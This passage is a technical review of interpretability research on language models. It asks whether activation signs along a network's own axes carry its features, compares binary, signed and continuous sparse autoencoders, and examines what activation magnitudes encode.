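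Neither version of Nalagatla's paper reports this control. The shuffled signs in the next-token experiment can't replace it, because a shuffled code is nearly at right angles to the original vector and so should fail under both explanations. The networks with random weights don't help either, because they test whether training created the categories, not whether the categories line up with the axes.

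The rotation test has a complication when a few coordinates are very large, as in the earlier example of 999 coordinates with magnitude 1 and one with magnitude 30.

| Relative error | Whole vector | Large coordinate | Other coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in the original axes | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| Signs after a random rotation | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

Rotation improves the overall reconstruction but spreads the large coordinate's error over all the others. If the readout gives that coordinate little weight, signs taken without rotation will do better than signs taken after it, even if the other coordinates aren't individually meaningful. A fair test would keep the largest coordinates at full precision in both versions and, in the rotated one, rotate only the rest.

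To test the category detectors in the same way, one would apply a single random rotation to the hidden states of the whole vocabulary, take signs, and build new detectors from the same example words. The full detectors might do nearly as well as before, since many signs along random axes preserve the angles between vectors. If the original axes are special, the score of the best single coordinate is more likely to fall than that of the full detectors.

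### Rotation before compression

Engineers who compress vectors often rotate them first. In DRIVE, Vargaftik and colleagues rotate each vector at random before taking its signs, and the receiver reverses the rotation. This keeps the expected error at about 0.36 even when the vector has outliers. TurboQuant also rotates vectors at random before rounding them.

These methods remove any relation between individual coordinates and content, yet they still reconstruct vectors well. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that a network's own axes are meaningful. The results don't settle whether the axes matter for next-token prediction, because DRIVE compresses the updates that computers exchange during training, not a language model's hidden states.

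### Evidence that would survive a rotation

Nalagatla offers other evidence that features line up with the axes, but much of it would look the same along different ones.

One experiment trained two classifiers for each category, a logistic regression and a small neural network that can combine coordinates in nonlinear ways. With 4,000 examples, the regression had a mean AUC of 0.9992 and the network 0.9987. Nalagatla concludes that combining coordinates brings no practical benefit. But logistic regression already combines coordinates, since its score is a weighted sum of all of them. Rotating the inputs would rotate its weights and leave its AUC unchanged. The result therefore shows that a flat boundary separates the categories, but not whether that boundary aligns with the coordinate axes.

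The signs of the regression's weights also matched the detector's expected signs on 99.9% of the coordinates compared. This would happen along any axes on which the coordinates are only weakly correlated, because the sign of each weight then depends mostly on whether the category's average on that coordinate is above or below the average for everything else. The detector chooses its expected sign by the same comparison.

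Nalagatla and colleagues also looked at keys and values, two sets of vectors that attention blocks compute from the hidden state. The best single coordinate for a category had a mean AUC of 0.842 to 0.895 in these vectors, compared with 0.854 to 0.877 in the residual stream. They conclude that attention preserves structure along the axes. However, each key or value coordinate is a weighted sum of all the residual stream's coordinates, so its axis differs from those of the residual stream. If categories are equally easy to detect after this mixing, many sets of axes may work for detecting them, although training could also have aligned each set with the categories separately.

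The earlier version also tried to show that feedforward units write the sign patterns. For each feature, Nalagatla selected the 200 units whose output weights best matched the expected signs and took a majority vote at each coordinate. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the vote matched a median of 79% of the signs. However, the method selects and scores the units on the same coordinates, which produces a high match even by chance. With random weights, the best 200 of 9,216 units would each match about 54% of the signs in a feature of average size (897 coordinates), and their majority vote would match about 87%. Nalagatla reports a control with random weights for single units but not for the vote.

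The single-unit result is sounder. For 6% of features, at least one unit matched more than 70% of the signs, and with random weights no unit did. This shows that a unit's output direction lies close to a feature's direction, but rotating both would not change the angle between them. The later version claims only that the signs of the units' own activations reveal categories, and says it doesn't establish that those units write those categories.

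### Where preferred axes come from

The architecture makes the axes special inside a feedforward layer because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating these axes can change what the network computes.

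This reasoning doesn't cover all the networks that Göring and colleagues studied. For vision transformers, they took signs from the output of the last block. This output is the residual stream, where no activation function acts on the coordinates.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why one would expect the residual stream to have no preferred axes. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so if we rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to match, the model computes the same function. Normalisation is the only obvious obstacle, because subtracting the mean and multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight both depend on the axes.

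Trained transformers have preferred axes, because a few coordinates are consistently much larger than the rest. Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is computed by subtracting the mean from a vector's coordinates, then dividing the average of their fourth powers by the square of their average square. It is 3 for Gaussian coordinates and higher when the tails are heavy. In a model with 200 million parameters, the hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, but a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

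They then tested possible causes:

- **Normalisation.** They removed the mean subtraction and gave all coordinates one shared weight. The tails stayed as heavy as before or became heavier.
- **Rounding in computer arithmetic.** They rotated every matrix in the trained model, and the loss barely changed.
- **Training.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and kurtosis in the stream was about 3. When every block used the same rotation, heavy tails reappeared along the axes in which the blocks did their calculations.

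After ruling out other causes, they suspected Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. On the first step, this divides each gradient by its own magnitude, leaving only its sign. A gradient of (3, 1) therefore produces a step along the line of (1, 1), 27° away from the gradient. If one axis lined up with the gradient, the step would follow the gradient exactly. Ordinary gradient descent follows the gradient regardless of the axes.

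In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus compared optimizers on a language model with 12 million parameters. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) modified Adam to compute its running averages along rotated axes, which effectively eliminated the outliers.

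The preference for coordinate axes seems to be a side effect of the per-weight scaling that makes Adam fast. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a version of Adam with one shared scale needed about eight times as many steps to fit the training data. *S2D* (2026) concludes from such studies that outliers are artefacts of optimisation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues instead that outliers help training by changing how normalisation rescales the other coordinates. The two views are partly compatible. A large component in any direction would change the vector's length and so the rescaling, and Adam could explain why that component ends up on an axis.

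Nalagatla and colleagues cite the findings of Elhage and colleagues as the precondition for reading signs along the standard axes. But those findings concern a few very large coordinates and don't show that the thousands of ordinary coordinates each have their own content. Large coordinates also make sign-only reconstruction worse than it would be along random axes.

Caples and Neuhaus have two models with the same design and loss, one with preferred axes and one without. Comparing them would be another way to test whether signs work because of preferred axes. If single coordinates detected categories equally well in both models, preferred axes would not be the reason.

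### How independent are the signs?

Nalagatla's other main argument is that the signs of different coordinates share almost no information. For 1,000 random pairs of coordinates in Qwen 3.5-4B, the mean mutual information was 0.0014 bits out of a possible 1. That is very little for any one pair, but 2,560 coordinates form about 3.3 million pairs, so the signs could still share substantial information overall.

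When two signs have a weak correlation r, their mutual information is approximately

I ≈ r² / (2 ln 2) bits

so a mean of 0.0014 bits corresponds to a mean r² of 0.0019 and a typical correlation of about 0.04. To see what this means for the whole layer, we can use the effective dimension, which is the number of unrelated, equally variable directions that would give the same overall level of correlation. For D coordinates with equal variance, it equals D² divided by the sum of all squared correlations. That sum contains D ones, for each coordinate with itself, and D(D − 1) terms that average r². Therefore

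effective dimension = D / (1 + (D − 1)·r²) = 2,560 / (1 + 2,559 × 0.00194) ≈ 430

This calculation, which is not in either version of the paper, shows that the published figure is compatible with signs that vary over about a sixth as many directions as there are coordinates. The same formula gives these values for isolated tokens in all four models.

| Model | Coordinates | Mean bits, earlier version | Effective dimension | Mean bits, later version | Effective dimension |
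|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.0014 | 430 | 0.0008 | 670 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.0011 | 520 | 0.0003 | 1,240 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.0051 | 140 | 0.0012 | 520 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.0014 | 470 | 0.0036 | 190 |

The estimates are rough because each mean comes from only 1,000 pairs, and they differ a lot between versions. The later version gives effective dimensions between about 570 and 1,130 for running text. The earlier version reports that context lowers mutual information in every model, but in the later version's measurements, context raises it slightly in Qwen 3.5-4B and triples it in Gemma.

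Checking only pairs of signs can also miss dependence among larger groups. Suppose two signs are independent, each is equally likely to be positive or negative, and a third is always their product. Any two of the three are then independent, but together those two determine the remaining one.

Low mutual information between signs isn't evidence that the standard axes are special either. If the hidden states are roughly Gaussian and centred on zero, and themselves have an effective dimension of about 200, signs along random axes in 2,560 dimensions would also share about 0.0014 bits per pair. The rotation test could easily be extended to measure mutual information after a random rotation.

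Nalagatla replies to such objections that the claim is about "functional independence", not strict statistical independence, meaning that combining coordinates in more complicated ways has no practical benefit for reading features. The comparison between logistic regression and the neural network supports this for nonlinear combinations. It doesn't show that each coordinate can be read separately, because the regression learns all its weights together.

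Nalagatla also claims only that the standard axes are good enough for practical use, not that they are "the unique or optimal feature basis". That claim could still be true if the standard axes did no better than random ones, because a detector doesn't need special axes to be useful. But such a result would undermine the claim that the remaining problem is to catalogue what each coordinate encodes, since we would learn little about the model from a catalogue of arbitrary axes.

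### Counting patterns

Both versions argue that signs have so much capacity that a network hardly needs superposition. A feature can require a coordinate to be positive, require it to be negative, or ignore it. With D coordinates, this gives 3ᴰ − 1 possible patterns, excluding the one that ignores every coordinate, or about 10¹²²¹ for D = 2,560.

This counts every pattern one could look for, but a hidden state can't store them all independently. With two coordinates there are eight patterns, but the signs have only four possible states. The state (+1, +1) matches "first positive", "second positive" and "both positive", and rules out the other five. In general, D signs hold at most D bits, so at most D features can be on or off in every combination.

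More features can fit if only a few are active at a time. Nalagatla and colleagues' largest catalogue has 682,323 concepts, found in Qwen 3.5-4B. Counting alone shows that 2,560 bits could identify any set of about 190 active concepts from this catalogue, but not many more. Superposition also stores many rarely active features in fewer dimensions.

The two ideas are closer than the paper suggests, because a sign pattern is itself a direction. Write the pattern as a vector π with +1 or −1 for each of the k coordinates it uses and 0 for the others. If s is the hidden state's sign code, the share of matching signs is

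score = ½ + (π · s) / 2k

Counting matches is therefore the same as projecting the sign code onto π. In 2,560 dimensions, at most 2,560 such directions can all be at right angles to each other, so a larger catalogue must contain directions that overlap.

Features that share coordinates interfere when several are active. If m active concepts use the same coordinates with unrelated expected signs, and each coordinate takes the sign that most of them require, that sign is wrong for any concept that expects the opposite one.

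| Active concepts | Expected score of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.58 |

An inactive concept scores 0.50 on average. In the Qwen 3.5-4B catalogue, the median concept uses 137 coordinates, so its score would vary by about 0.04 by chance. With 25 active concepts, about 3% of the inactive ones would score above 0.58, or about 20,000 false detections across the full catalogue. Real concepts share only some of their coordinates, so the interference would be weaker, but it would still grow with the number of active concepts.

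Nalagatla and colleagues respond that concepts can share coordinates without interfering, because the detector scores each concept only on its own coordinates. As evidence, they report that the average overlap between concepts is at most 0.001. But this measures shared vocabulary tokens, not shared coordinates or how well a detector works when both concepts are active. In the earlier version, features shared about 35% of their coordinates.

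They also say that the number of concepts depends on how readily the method merges similar ones, and that they "do not refute superposition". They argue more narrowly that packing features along overlapping directions is "not the only available mechanism" for storing many of them. The number of patterns cannot establish even this, because the patterns are themselves overlapping directions.

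## Learned dictionaries whose features are only on or off

The sign patterns in Nalagatla and colleagues' catalogue are overlapping directions made up of +1s, −1s and 0s. A sparse autoencoder also describes a hidden state with overlapping directions, called features, but it learns them from the model's hidden states and gives each one a strength that varies with the input. As with signs and magnitudes, we can ask whether it matters how strongly a feature fires or only that it fires.

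### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives the standard form. An encoder turns a hidden state x into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns f back into an estimate of x:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and W_dec has many more columns than x has coordinates. The function σ sets most strengths to zero and never outputs a negative number. In a TopK autoencoder, for example, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x′.

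Suppose two features fire on the token "dogs", one for animals at strength 2.0 and one for plurals at 0.5. The estimate is 2.0 times the animal direction plus 0.5 times the plural direction plus a constant. The label "animal" explains why the first feature fired, but not why its strength was 2.0 instead of 1.2. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that to explain the feature fully, one must either account for the strength or claim that it has no significance.

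That paper tested the second option by letting each node in its models take only two values, chosen to do the least damage. Some nodes didn't seem to fit this scheme. One had three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

### Training features to be 0 or 1

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained dictionaries from the start with features that are only on or off. They worried that many features make sense only when they fire strongly, and that an autoencoder can encode uninterpretable information in the exact strengths. One feature in their ordinary dictionary fired inside Python documentation strings when its strength was in the top 70% of its range, but in many unrelated contexts at lower strengths.

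Their change is a single step after TopK, which replaces every positive strength with 1. This creates a problem for training, because a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump. A small change to a weight usually changes nothing, so the training procedure can't tell which way to adjust it. The usual solution is a straight-through estimator:

1. Use the real step when computing the output.
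2. When working out how to adjust the weights, pretend that the step was a smooth S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) and use that curve's slope.

The decoder can still give an on-off feature a typical strength by making its direction longer or shorter. This is the learned equivalent of multiplying a sign by its conditional mean magnitude, and it works only if the lengths can vary. Quirke and colleagues describe a standard autoencoder as having directions of length 1, but they don't say whether they dropped this constraint for binary autoencoders. If they kept it, every active feature adds a vector of the same length, and some of the extra error comes from the lack of a separate scale for each feature.

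They dropped the rule for transcoders, which most of their experiments used. A transcoder has the same design as an autoencoder but predicts a feedforward block's output from its input. Theirs also had a direct linear path from input to output. They trained binary and continuous versions with the same k on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, using three random seeds.

The binary versions explained less of the variance in the target vectors. They also increased the language model's loss more when Quirke and colleagues replaced the original vector with the reconstruction.

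### Are on-off features easier to interpret?

To score a feature, Quirke and colleagues had a language model write an explanation from 40 examples. The model then used that explanation to sort 50 passages where the feature fired from 50 where it didn't. It judged whole passages in the detection test and a highlighted token in the fuzzing test. The score is F1, which combines the share of "active" judgments that are correct with the share of active passages found.

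On SmolLM2-135M, binary features matched or beat continuous ones when all features were weighted equally. When features were weighted by how often they fired, continuous features scored slightly higher. The difference came from a group of binary features that fired very often and were poorly described by their explanations. At layer 9, one binary feature fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%.

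A single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B gave a more favourable result.

| F1 score, SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, features count equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, features count equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary features score higher than continuous ones on all four measures here, although the paper's abstract says that continuous features do slightly better after weighting. But half the passages are active, so a judge who called every passage active would get an F1 of 0.667. The continuous features' scores of 0.658 and 0.670 are no real evidence that their explanations worked, and the weighted detection score for binary features is only slightly better.

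High scores can also overstate how well an explanation fits. One binary feature with perfect scores had the explanation "the verb 'search' or its variants", yet it failed to fire on several uses of that word. The test missed this because it drew the inactive passages at random, and few of them mentioned searching.

Quirke and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend binary coders for most purposes. The binary versions did better at finding known concepts with a classifier that uses only a few features. At layer 9, for example, they scored 66.9, compared with 60.3 for continuous ones. They led at three of the four layers tested and trailed at the first. (The paper's text says that they did worse until further training, but its table shows the same pattern before and after.)

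Two other studies took features trained with strengths and reduced them to on or off. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that this made classifiers worse. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), classifiers using on-off features summed over a text beat those trained on hidden states, though keeping the strengths worked better still in some settings. Strengths clearly help reconstruction, but it isn't clear that they help classification.

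### The binary autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a design without TopK in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Feature i is 1 if its weighted sum of the hidden state's components is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The sum has no constant term, so every boundary passes through the origin, and the code records only the hidden state's signs along learned directions. It therefore can't record the hidden state's length. It can still distinguish a weak feature from a strong one, because increasing one component of the hidden state also changes the hidden state's direction.

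Without TopK, something else has to keep most features off. The training loss has three parts:

- the distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction;
- an entropy penalty, −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a batch of 512 hidden states on which feature i is on;
- a penalty on the covariance between features, which discourages them from switching on together.

The entropy penalty is largest for features that are on about a third of the time and zero for features that are always on or always off. The penalty applies to a whole batch, so it targets features that fire on many inputs, whereas TopK only limits how many features fire on each input.

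The same formula estimates how much information a set of hidden states contains. The sum of the features' entropies equals the entropy of the whole code only if the features are independent, which is why the loss includes the covariance penalty. Low covariance between pairs doesn't guarantee independence, so the sum could still be too high. As printed, the formula also leaves out the term for a feature being off, −(1 − pᵢ)·log₂(1 − pᵢ), so a feature that is on half the time counts as 0.5 bits instead of 1.

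Cho and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial vectors. Each vector was the sum of a random subset of r orthogonal directions, so the true entropy was r bits. The estimates matched r, but they were too high without the two penalties. It's hard to see how the printed formula could match r if each bit took one feature, so either the formula is incomplete or the code used more than one feature per bit. The test is also easy, because on-off features describe these vectors perfectly. For real hidden states, the estimate measures the entropy of the code, not of the vectors.

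In Llama 3.2-1B, the estimated entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, reaching a higher value in deeper layers. It fell as more solved examples of a task were added to the prompt. Cho and colleagues interpret this fall as the model removing information that the task doesn't need.

### Results against ordinary autoencoders

Cho and colleagues compared their binary autoencoder with five others with the same number of features, four per coordinate of the hidden state. The table shows the strongest all-round competitor, TopK, on Llama 3.2-1B. A feature counts as active if it was prominent on more than eight of the tested tokens. The score is the share of held-out tokens that fit a language model's explanation of the feature.

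| Layer | Error, TopK | Error, binary | Active features, TopK | Active features, binary | Score, TopK | Score, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.439 | 0.422 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.450 | 0.370 |
| 11 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 3,417 | 5,464 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| 14 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.389 | 0.324 |

The binary autoencoder has more active features at three of the four layers, but a lower average score and a higher error at all four. Cho and colleagues say that its error doesn't differ significantly from the others'. That is roughly fair for TopK but not for the plain ReLU autoencoder, whose error at layer 14 was 0.00003, less than a thousandth of the binary autoencoder's. The ReLU autoencoder may have reached this low error by using many features at once, since the comparison fixes only the size of the dictionary.

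They attribute the lower scores to complex features that are hard for a language model to describe. They report the best average score of all after removing some low-scoring features, but removing low scores raises any average.

They also steered the model with the features. They subtracted the average code for prompts without solved examples from the average code for prompts with eight, kept the 256 largest differences, and decoded the result into a direction. Adding this direction to the hidden state improved accuracy on prompts without examples more than the other autoencoders' directions did. However, averaging over 512 codes produces graded values, so the steering didn't use purely on-off features.

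### Equal features or equal bits?

All these comparisons give both codes the same number of features, which puts the binary code at a disadvantage because an on-off feature carries less information. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, provide a way to correct for this. If L features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, describing one hidden state takes at most

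L · (B + log₂ D) bits

For each active feature, log₂ D bits specify which of the dictionary's D features it is, and B bits specify how strongly it is active. One example is an autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength. The total is 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits, of which the strengths take up 455, about a third.

An on-off feature needs only the 14.6 bits, so the same budget pays for 96 on-off features instead of 65. The exact number depends on how one counts:

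| Way of counting | On-off features for the price of 65 with strengths |
|---|---|
| 7 bits per strength, formula above | 96 |
| 2 bits per strength, formula above | 73 |
| 7 bits per strength, order of features ignored | 121 |

The last row is higher because it leaves out the bits that the formula counts for the order of the features, which carries no information. Without those bits, naming 65 features takes about 647 bits instead of 950, so the strengths account for a larger share of the total. The middle row matters because 7 bits may be more than the decoder needs. A fair test would first find the coarsest strengths that work almost as well as exact ones.

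Neither Quirke and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues compare codes that use the same number of bits. Quirke and colleagues' runs nearly allow this comparison, because they trained both kinds of transcoder with k set to 16, 32, 64 and 128. An equal-bit comparison would pair a continuous transcoder with a binary one whose k is about 1.5 times as large. This might remove some of the binary transcoder's extra error, but the two would no longer be equally sparse.

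In a compression test on the four layers above, the binary autoencoder's reconstructions had a cosine of 0.68 to 0.82 with the hidden states. The network's own signs along the original axes would give 0.80 if the coordinates were Gaussian, and they use up to 2,048 bits per hidden state in this model. Cho and colleagues' entropy estimates for the model's hidden states stayed below 700 bits. If those estimates are right, the learned code achieves similar quality with about a third of the bits, but its decoder has to be trained and stored. This comparison is rough because real hidden states have outliers, which would lower the cosine for ordinary signs.

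### Where the lost strength goes

An on-off dictionary can use extra features to approximate how strongly a feature is active. In the toy models of superposition, an active feature's strength was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A single on-off feature gives the decoder only one value to guess whenever the feature is active, and guessing ½ leaves an average squared error of 1/12. Adding a second on-off feature in the same direction, which switches on above ½, lets the decoder choose between ¼ and ¾ and cuts the error to 1/48.

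A strength of 7 bits has 128 levels, so one could replace each feature with 128 on-off features, one for each level. The bit formula gives the same total either way, because 7 + log₂ 25,000 = log₂ 3,200,000, but the dictionary would grow from 25,000 directions to 3.2 million. Recording strength is therefore more compact than using many nearly identical features.

Cho and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that something like this happens. They let the decoder combine groups of bits into a single graded strength while keeping the number of decoder directions fixed.

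| Bits per feature | Reconstruction error | Active features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

With four bits per feature, the error falls by 40% and the number of active features by almost half. Cho and colleagues propose that this happens because the binary version splits a continuous attribute into several features, which the graded version merges again. The results fit this explanation, but the team didn't check whether the features that disappeared were different levels of the same attribute. The total number of bits also quadruples from the first row to the last, so the lower error doesn't show that recording strengths is a better use of a fixed number of bits.

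In Quirke and colleagues' dictionaries, the extra information seems to be carried by the very frequent features. They suspect that these features carry what the low strengths previously carried, and that features with several unrelated meanings may be impossible to eliminate. Part of this has a simpler explanation. Like a sign, an on-off feature carries a full bit only if it is on half the time, and far less if it rarely fires. Training that rewards only reconstruction should therefore favour frequent features once strengths are removed, whether or not the low strengths carried hidden information.

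The frequent features probably carry useful information. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by interpretability into groups that fired equally often in total, then removed one group at a time. The loss increased by a similar amount for every group except two highly interpretable ones. Cho and colleagues' entropy penalty removes such frequent features, but their dictionary has more active features at most layers instead. The lost information about activation strength therefore seems to reappear as features in both designs, and the training loss affects whether those features are frequent or numerous. Trying to predict an ordinary autoencoder's activation strengths from the extra on-off features alone could confirm this.

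### One direction for two opposite meanings

Ordinary sparse autoencoders lose sign information because they discard negative feature strengths. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that a non-negative strength can't represent both ends of an axis such as male and female, so the autoencoder needs two features with opposite directions. Their version keeps the k values with the largest magnitudes, whatever their sign. One of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that differed only in that word. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such two-signed features as effectively doubling the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters.

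Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, work out how common opposite pairs must be for this to pay off. Suppose a fraction p of all features come in such pairs. A signed dictionary needs one direction per pair, so its width falls from H to H(1 − p/2). Each signed feature needs four extra parameters, for two thresholds and two scales. With d coordinates, the signed version is smaller if

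(1 − p/2) · (d + 4) < d, which means p > 8/(d + 4)

For d = 2,048, the break-even point is 0.39%, or about one feature in 256.

Using signed features halves the dictionary, which saves parameters but not bits. Identifying each active feature takes one bit less, since log₂(D/2) = log₂ D − 1, but recording its sign adds that bit back.

The gate in their autoencoder sets a feature to +1 if its input is above one threshold, sets it to −1 if the input is below another, and turns it off in between. A separate path sets the feature's strength. They tested the autoencoder in the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B with about 64 active features per token. The table shows how much more variance (R²) a signed dictionary of 16,384 features explained than one-sided dictionaries did.

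| Model and location | Against 16,384 one-sided features | Against 32,768 one-sided features | Signed features used on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, feedforward output | +0.017 | +0.016 | 28% |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 | 14% |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0001 | +0.0005 | 48% |
| SmolLM3-3B, feedforward output | +0.013 | +0.022 | 77% |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.006 | −0.007 | 32% |
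| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.002 | −0.001 | 8% |

A signed dictionary does about as well as a one-sided one of twice the width, and better on feedforward outputs. But many of the one-sided features never fired. On Pythia-1B's feedforward output, only about 8,600 of the 32,768 one-sided features (26%) ever fired, compared with almost all of the 16,384 signed features, so the signed dictionary had nearly twice as many features in use. Artificial data with 128 two-sided axes gives a cleaner comparison. On that data, 128 signed features had the same error as 256 one-sided ones (0.00996), while 128 one-sided features had an error of 0.0130.

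Wieciech and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the design one at a time. Without an extra loss that trains the gate directly, 98% of the features died. Giving positive and negative strengths the same scale made almost no difference (an R² of 0.742 instead of 0.741). When they chose features by largest magnitude instead of with learned thresholds, R² fell to 0.724 and 41% of the features died. The benefit therefore depends on how the gate is trained as well as on allowing two signs.

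They treat the share of features used on both sides as a lower bound on p. But a feature can fire on both sides without having opposite meanings, as in the toy models of superposition, which stored unrelated features in opposed pairs. One of their examples is positive for text about education-reform groups and negative for text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch, which aren't obviously opposites. On either model's feedforward output, at most one of the 64 features with the largest activations was strongly active on both sides, although as many as 77% of features there were used on both sides. They didn't test whether signed features are easier to interpret. Because they kept the activation strengths, their results don't show how well −1, 0 and +1 would work alone.

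### Signs in the network's axes and learned on-off features

A binary dictionary and a sign code both consist of bits, but success with one says little about the other.

| | Sign in the network's own axes | On-off feature in a learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| What decides its value | One coordinate | A weighted sum of all coordinates |
| How many there are | One per coordinate | Usually several per coordinate |
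| How often it is positive or on | Often about half the time | Usually rarely |
| What the other value contributes | The opposite direction | Nothing |
| Does it need training? | No | Yes |

An on-off feature has no strength of its own, but it can still depend on the magnitudes of the network's activations. For example, it can record which of two activations was larger, as the sign of a unit in a later layer can. Removing strengths from a dictionary therefore tests whether the decoder needs them, but not whether the encoder needs the original magnitudes.

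One could give a trained autoencoder sign-only reconstructions of a network's hidden states and count how many of the features active on the original states still fire. If most did, the signs would be enough to determine which learned features are active. Repeating the test with signs taken along randomly rotated axes would show whether the result depends on the network's own axes.

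## What the magnitudes carry

A readout that sums activations gives a large activation more influence than a small one, so an activation's magnitude could indicate how reliable its sign is. Magnitudes could also carry information that the signs don't, or provide input-independent constants that the network needs.

### Magnitude as confidence

The main evidence for this reading is Nalagatla's finding that the signs of the 800 largest coordinates predict the next token better than all the signs do. This finding tests reliability only indirectly, because the full sign code also enlarges thousands of small coordinates. A direct test would group a model's predictions by the probability that the signs alone give them, then check within each group whether predictions with larger magnitudes are right more often.

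The overall length of a hidden state can express confidence with some readouts but not others. Suppose an image classifier gives two classes scores of 1 and 0. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives the first class 0.73. If the readout adds no constants, doubling the hidden state doubles the scores and raises the probability to 0.88, although no sign has changed. In a language model, normalisation before the readout cancels the doubling and leaves every probability the same, so only the relative sizes of the coordinates can affect confidence.

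*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes a transformer that keeps the residual stream's direction as a fixed-length vector and tracks its original length as a separate number. That number acts as the decoding temperature, which controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top token. The model could therefore use the number to store its confidence, but checking whether it does would require comparing the number with the model's accuracy.

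### Storing a sequence by scale

Magnitudes can also carry information that the signs lack. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an example in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden state. The GRUs had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order.

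The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it appeared and used scale to mark its position. For example, two tokens might have directions A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1), with a scale of 1 in the first position and 0.1 in the second.

| Sequence | Hidden state | Sign code |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 1.1) | (+1, +1) |
| A, B | (1.1, 0.9) | (+1, +1) |
| B, A | (1.1, −0.9) | (+1, −1) |
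| B, B | (1.1, −1.1) | (+1, −1) |

To repeat "A, B", the network starts from the state (1.1, 0.9), whose signs identify the first token but not the second. The state's dot product is 2.0 with A and 0.2 with B, so the network outputs A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts A's direction from the state, which leaves (0.1, −0.1). This new state matches B best and has the same signs as B, so the signs now carry information that only the magnitudes carried one step earlier.

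In a wider state, adding the second token would change some of the signs. If the directions are random and the scales are 1 and 0.1, it would turn the vector by about 6° and change about two of 64 signs. With scales of 1 and 0.5, it would change about nine. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned their own scales for each coordinate, so these numbers are only a guide.

The researchers tested three explanations by altering the final hidden state to replace particular tokens, then checking whether the network repeated the new sequence. In the first explanation, each position has its own set of directions. In the second, each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own set. The third is based on scale.

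| Size of hidden state | Directions for each position | Directions for each pair | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When Csordás and colleagues held constant two of the parameters that relate scale to position, accuracy at size 64 fell from 87% to 21%, so scale matters in the small networks. In the large networks, altering separate directions works at least as well as altering scale, so the high scores in the last column don't show that these networks also store tokens by scale. The researchers think the scale method can imitate the way the large networks fill their directions one after another.

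Storing position by scale takes one direction per token, so 30 tokens need 30 directions. Giving each token a separate direction for each of nine positions would take 270, and the state has only 64 dimensions. But storing by scale suits reading a sequence in order, because the network has to remove the largest item to reach the next. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers store sequences this way.

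### Massive activations

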